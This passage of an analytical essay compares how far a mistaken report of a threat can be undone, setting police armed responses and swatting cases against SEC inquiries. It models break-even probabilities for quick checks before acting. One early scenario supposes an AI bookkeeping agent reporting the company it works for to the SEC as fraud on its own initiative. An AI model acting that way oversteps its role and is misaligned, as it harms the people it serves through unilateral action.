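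Such a test would have to consist mostly of harmless conversations, like the real queue, or the reviewers would be more alert than usual. Telling a 1% error rate from a 2% one would take several thousand harmless conversations instead of 200. A company that reads thousands of flags a month could collect that many within a year. The difference matters because at 2%, twice as many innocent people would have their names sent to police.

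## How far a mistaken armed response can be undone, compared with a regulatory inquiry

Even good reviewers will send police the names of some people who were never going to hurt anyone. The harm depends partly on whether anyone can correct the mistake afterward. Regulators also act on tips from strangers, and many of those tips are wrong, but regulators usually take months or years to do anything drastic.

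### A false tip at the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces American laws against investment fraud. It received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in the year to September 2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a copy of the agency's own announcement. Suppose an AI agent that does a company's bookkeeping finds a $20 million sale to a customer that does not seem to exist, and reports it to the SEC as fraud. The customer does exist, but has changed its name.

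Under the SEC's *Enforcement Manual* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, staff should first judge whether the complaint is reliable, detailed and about a possible breach of the securities laws. The manual sets no deadline for this. A vague complaint would probably go no further, but this one names a sale and an amount, so staff might open a "matter under inquiry," a preliminary look with a deliberately low threshold. They should normally close it or turn it into an investigation within 60 days. If they find the name change in public records during that time, the company may never learn that anyone suspected it.

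If SEC staff miss the mistake, they can open an investigation and ask for documents. They need a formal order to force people to hand over documents or testify. The head of enforcement used to be able to issue one, but the SEC's commissioners now have to approve it, according to JD Supra's *SEC Revises Enforcement Manual for the First Time Since 2017*. The investigation normally stays confidential and has no fixed length, but a single subpoena to the customer would probably clear up the mistake.

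If the staff never ask the customer and decide to recommend charges, they will usually send the company a Wells notice, which lists the proposed charges and invites a reply. They should also tell the company about important evidence it may not know of. The company typically gets four weeks to answer, in up to 40 pages or a 12-minute video, and can ask for a meeting, which should happen within four weeks of its answer. In this case, the company would need about one page to show the customer's old and new names.

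The staff then write a memo that has to cover the strengths and weaknesses of their case. Other SEC lawyers review it, and the commissioners vote on whether to go ahead. If they do, the SEC still has to prove its case. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *SEC v. Jarkesy*, anyone facing SEC civil penalties for fraud has a right to a jury. A company that loses normally has 60 days to appeal. The SEC says fraud cases are slow, "often requiring up to two or more years," as Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul* reports.

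Most SEC inquiries seem to end without charges. In fiscal 2025 the agency filed 456 enforcement actions and closed 1,095 matters without filing one, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026). The second number, which the SEC had never published before, does not measure how many tips were false, because staff also drop cases when the evidence is weak, the conduct is old or they are short of people.

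The SEC can skip most of these steps in an emergency. One commissioner, serving as duty officer, can approve a request for a court to freeze someone's assets, and staff need not send a Wells notice if it might prompt the suspect to move the money. Mistakes are also most likely to get through in these cases. In July 2023 the SEC persuaded a federal judge in Utah to freeze the assets of a cryptocurrency business called DEBT Box without hearing from the company first. An SEC lawyer had wrongly told the judge that the company was moving money overseas. The judge lifted the freeze that autumn and later ordered the SEC to pay about $1.8 million in costs. A regulator in a hurry can make the same kind of error as police in a hurry, but DEBT Box could still contest the mistake afterwards, which someone killed by police could not do.

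Regulatory inquiries may also get faster. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that the SEC's new AI office will spot anomalies earlier and lead to more frequent document requests with shorter deadlines. The SEC filed only 348 actions in fiscal 2026, so the office has not yet produced more cases.

### The harm a mistaken inquiry does

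A mistaken inquiry still harms a company, which has to pay lawyers, search its records and prepare witnesses whether or not it did anything wrong. Latham & Watkins' *SEC Investigations Guide* (2022) advises companies to aim for a quick end with as little disruption as possible, which implies that some disruption is expected.

News of an investigation can do further damage. Stuart and Denning write in an older guide, *Disclosure Issues in SEC Enforcement Actions and Investigations*, that no rule explicitly requires a company to disclose an investigation, but many companies decide that they should. In *Is “Not Guilty” the Same as “Innocent”?*, Solomon and Soltes (2021) studied firms under investigation for financial fraud and compared those that told investors with those that didn't. Even when the SEC never brought charges, the shares of the firms that disclosed did more than 10% worse over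 the following year, and their chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs. Some of those firms may have disclosed because they had more to worry about, so disclosure may not have caused the whole difference.

When the SEC drops a case, it usually sends a letter to say so. The letter means only that the staff have finished and have not recommended action at that time, and it does not clear anyone.

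People who are charged can wait much longer. In July 2019 the SEC and the Justice Department accused Gary Winemaster, the former chief executive of an engine maker, of fraud. A criminal court acquitted him in September 2021, and the SEC dropped its fraud allegations in June 2022, according to his lawyers at Latham & Watkins. By then he had spent almost three years publicly accused of a fraud that neither agency proved. He settled the two remaining counts without admitting or denying them.

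The harm from a mistaken regulatory inquiry can only be partly undone. Nobody can give back the years a person loses to it, and someone who loses a career at 58 may not find another. But the accused person can hire a lawyer, produce a missing document and sometimes recover money, none of which is possible for someone police have killed.

### From a phone call to an armed entry

Police can respond to a report in very different ways. Suppose a chatbot company tells them that a man has written about killing his wife, but the man is a novelist.

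A detective could telephone the wife, who might explain about the novel within a minute. If the detective gets the wrong impression from the call, an apology can still fix most of the harm. A daytime visit takes longer to arrange, but the detective can see who lives there, ask about guns and perhaps look at the manuscript. Both methods are risky if the threat is real. A clumsy call, for example, could warn the man or put his wife in more danger.

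If the report says an attack is about to happen, patrol officers may reach the house within minutes. They can still keep their distance and phone the people inside, which can reveal a mistake before an officer points a gun at anyone.

Officers who surround the house and call people out have less room for error, because they may have only seconds to interpret a frightened resident's hand movements. Andrew Finch died at this stage in Wichita. A call-out can also go well. On 21 September 2026, a caller in Wahpeton, North Dakota, said that a girl had been shot, that he still had the gun and that he would not come out. A girl came out and told officers she was the only person inside, and police established that the report was false (Erickson, 2026, *‘Officers better know how to shoot’ Wahpeton 911 call turns out to be swatting*).

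A forced entry leaves the least time. The people inside may take the police for burglars, and each side may reach for a gun because the other has one. Axeel Melendez's lawyers say this happened in Tucson in April 2026. Their claim, as summarized in KGUN 9's *Tucson man files claim alleging deputies ignored swatting warnings before shooting left*, adds several details to the case:

- Melendez had told 911 about the hackers' threat, and officials assured him they would contact him if another suspicious report came in.
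- The false report came from an invalid out-of-state number.
- A deputy warned over the radio that it might be swatting.
- Deputies then broke his bedroom window and entered, and he picked up the family's handgun because he thought they were intruders.

These are allegations, and Police1 instead described Melendez as the caller. If the claim is right, the sheriff's department had most of the information it needed to catch the mistake but did not pause to use it. A phone call to Melendez would have taken less time than breaking in. Law & Crime reports that he and his mother are seeking $176 million, but the money would not restore his ability to walk.

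The report in Wahpeton was at least as frightening as the one in Tucson, and police received both. What officers did at the house therefore mattered a great deal, although luck and the presence of a gun did too. A detective who telephones about a tip works much like an SEC lawyer who writes to a company. But some regulators have armed staff, such as the Food and Drug Administration's criminal investigators, who search buildings. People who argue over whether an AI report should go to "the police" or "a regulator" are often arguing about how quickly someone with a gun will act on it.

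The choice of recipient still matters, because regulators can rarely stop an imminent attack. They handle problems such as fraud, unsafe drugs and faulty products. The SEC can ask a judge to freeze a bank account overnight, but it has no one to send to stop an attack at a school. Its manual tells staff to refer complaints that belong to another agency, so a murder threat sent to the SEC would at best reach police late. Police could benefit from asking the accused for an explanation, as the SEC does, but they can seldom wait four weeks for an answer.

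### Why waiting can have value

Economists have formalized the idea that people should hesitate before doing something they can't undo. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop wilderness when nobody yet knows how valuable it is. People who preserve it now can still develop it later, but they can't get it back if they develop it and then discover that it was precious.

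For example, suppose a dam would be worth 10 units, and the valley it would flood will turn out to be worth either 4 or 14, with equal chances. The valley is worth 9 on average, so building the dam looks slightly better. But suppose a survey next year will reveal the valley's true value. By waiting, people can keep the valley if it is worth 14 and build the dam if it is worth 4, for an average of 12. Waiting is better than building now as long as a year's delay loses less than 2 units.

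That extra 2 is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Waiting has this value only if something is learned during the delay, in this case from the survey. The value does not depend on anyone disliking risk, since the example uses only averages. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later related the idea to similar work on companies deciding when to commit to an investment.

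The argument applies fairly well to armed police. A killing is irreversible, the report may be false, and a phone call can often provide better information. Officers who wait nearby can still go in later.

An attack cannot be undone either. If a man is about to shoot his family, waiting five minutes for more information is also an irreversible choice, and police may learn only that he has started shooting. Environmental economists ran into much the same problem. Damage to an ecosystem may be permanent, but the money spent preventing it may also be unrecoverable. When both sides of a decision are irreversible, no simple rule favors waiting.

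I think this reply succeeds against a general preference for delay, but not against a short check. 

### Counting deaths only

Some arithmetic shows how short the check has to be. Let *p* be the chance that a report is true, *q* the chance that an armed response to a false report kills an innocent person, and *B* the average number of lives police save when a report is true. Suppose *q* is 0.001, or one death in 1,000 responses, which is somewhat higher than the rough estimate for all swatting calls because responses at homes are more dangerous. Suppose also that *B* is 0.6, as it would be if an attacker would kill three people and police had a one-in-five chance of preventing it.

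Sending armed police to every report saves *pB* lives per report and loses *q*(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* = *q* ÷ (*q* + *B*), which is about 0.17%, or one true report in 600. If *p* is higher, sending armed police to every report saves more lives than ignoring them all.

A check that removes 90% of the false reports and keeps all the true ones would prevent 0.9*q*(1 − *p*) deaths per report, but the delay would lose some share of *B*. The check saves lives overall if that share is below 0.9*q*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*pB*). The table gives the results for 10,000 reports.

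| Chance a report is true | Lives saved without a check | Innocent people killed without a check | Largest share of *B* the check can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 | 10 | All of it |
| 1% | 60 | 10 | 15% |
| 10% | 600 | 9 | 1.4% |
| 50% | 3,000 | 5 | 0.15% |

The limit falls quickly because any delay endangers more lives when more reports are true, while the number of innocent people at risk hardly changes.

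The number of minutes that 15% represents depends on how soon the attack will come. If the chance of preventing it falls steadily to zero over 20 minutes, a check on reports that are 1% likely to be true can take three minutes, which is enough to call the house. For reports that are 10% likely to be true, the check can take only 16 seconds. If police have a week, the limits are about 25 hours and a little over two hours. This extra time for checking adds to the case for reporting threats early.

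A check also loses lives if it wrongly dismisses a true report. In the earlier example of human review, reviewers dismissed one real threat in ten. If 10% of reports were true, that error rate would lead to 60 deaths per 10,000 reports, while the check would save about eight lives. So a check that can cancel a response has to be extremely good at recognizing real threats. Making the calls while officers drive is much safer because it doesn't delay the response.

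Using the same numbers, suppose officers who stay behind cover and phone first are 80% less likely to kill an innocent person, but save 5% fewer lives when the report is true. Over 10,000 reports, each with a 1% chance of being true, they would save 57 people and kill two, while officers who went straight in would save 60 and kill ten. The cautious approach is better at 1% and worse at 10%, and the two are equal at about 2.6%. Both are better than doing nothing at 1% and at 10%. On these assumptions, the fact that a death can't be undone is a good reason to check quickly and approach cautiously, but it does little to justify a company not reporting at all.

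Two choices in this calculation favor sending armed police. It compares them with doing nothing, when the real alternative may be sending a detective. If a detective's visit would save 0.5 lives per true report, armed officers would save only 0.1 more, and the break-even point rises to about 1% even if the detective's visit carries no risk. The calculation also treats a death that police cause as no worse than one they fail to prevent. Many people would disagree, since police have a special duty not to kill an innocent person. If a death they cause counts ten times as much, the break-even point is about 1.6%.

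### Injuries, trauma, arrests and large numbers of reports

Deaths are the rarest harm. If 10,000 reports each have a 1% chance of being true, armed officers would visit about 9,900 households by mistake. About ten people would die. Others would be shot and survive, spend months in custody or no longer feel safe at home, like the Baytown couple Wallace interviewed after their second false report. MindSite News reported 78 uses of non-fatal force for every death in mental health crises. Nobody has tested whether false reports follow the same ratio, but if they did, the ten deaths would come with about 780 uses of non-fatal force.

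Some mistaken responses do no lasting harm. In October 2026, many officers responded to a false report of gunfire in White Plains, New York, searched the area and found no victims, according to News 12 Westchester's *Shots fired report triggers massive police response in White Plains swatting scare* (2026).

Suppose the fear, injuries and arrests from an average mistaken visit count for one hundredth as much as a death. That is ten times the expected harm from the assumed risk of a death, and it raises the break-even point from 0.17% to about 1.8%. At a 10% chance that a report is true, the check can now lose up to 15% of *B* and still be worthwhile, compared with 1.4% before, so a phone call is much easier to justify. But attackers also wound and terrify people they don't kill, so *B* should rise too, which partly offsets the change.

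When a company makes many reports, armed responses can save more people than they kill overall even if the weakest reports lead to more deaths than they prevent. Suppose a company makes 1,000 referrals, 5% of them true. By the same arithmetic as before, counting deaths only, armed responses save 30 people and kill one. The company then lowers its threshold and adds 9,000 weaker referrals, of which 0.1% are true. Across all 10,000, police save about 35 people and kill ten, so the program still seems to work, but the added referrals save only five people and kill nine. A company should therefore judge a lower threshold by the cases it adds. Those cases also take officers away from other emergencies, as ShotSpotter alerts did in Chicago.

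### The inputs nobody has measured

All of these results depend on guessed values. The chance that a report is true would be the easiest one to estimate if companies and police published what officers found after each referral.

The chance that an armed response kills an innocent person is harder to estimate because there is no official count of either the deaths or the responses. Reporters have had to do their own count even of bystanders shot by police, a more visible kind of mistake. CBS News' *Innocent bystander shot by police is one of dozens of cases nationwide* found more than 50 cases in police records, body-camera footage, court documents and local news. That total can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many armed responses put bystanders at risk.

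The break-even point rises to 1.6% if *q* is really ten times higher, at 0.01, or if *B* is ten times lower, at 0.06. If both are the case, about one report in seven has to be true before sending armed police to all of them saves lives.

*B* may never be known precisely. When police visit a man who has written about killing his wife and nobody dies, they may have prevented a murder, or he might never have committed one. Researchers could compare similar threats that companies did and did not refer, but the referred ones will usually have looked more dangerous from the start. The harm from delay is easier to study. Police could record when each threat was written, when they received it and when the attack was due or took place, and work out how often a ten-minute check would have made them too late.
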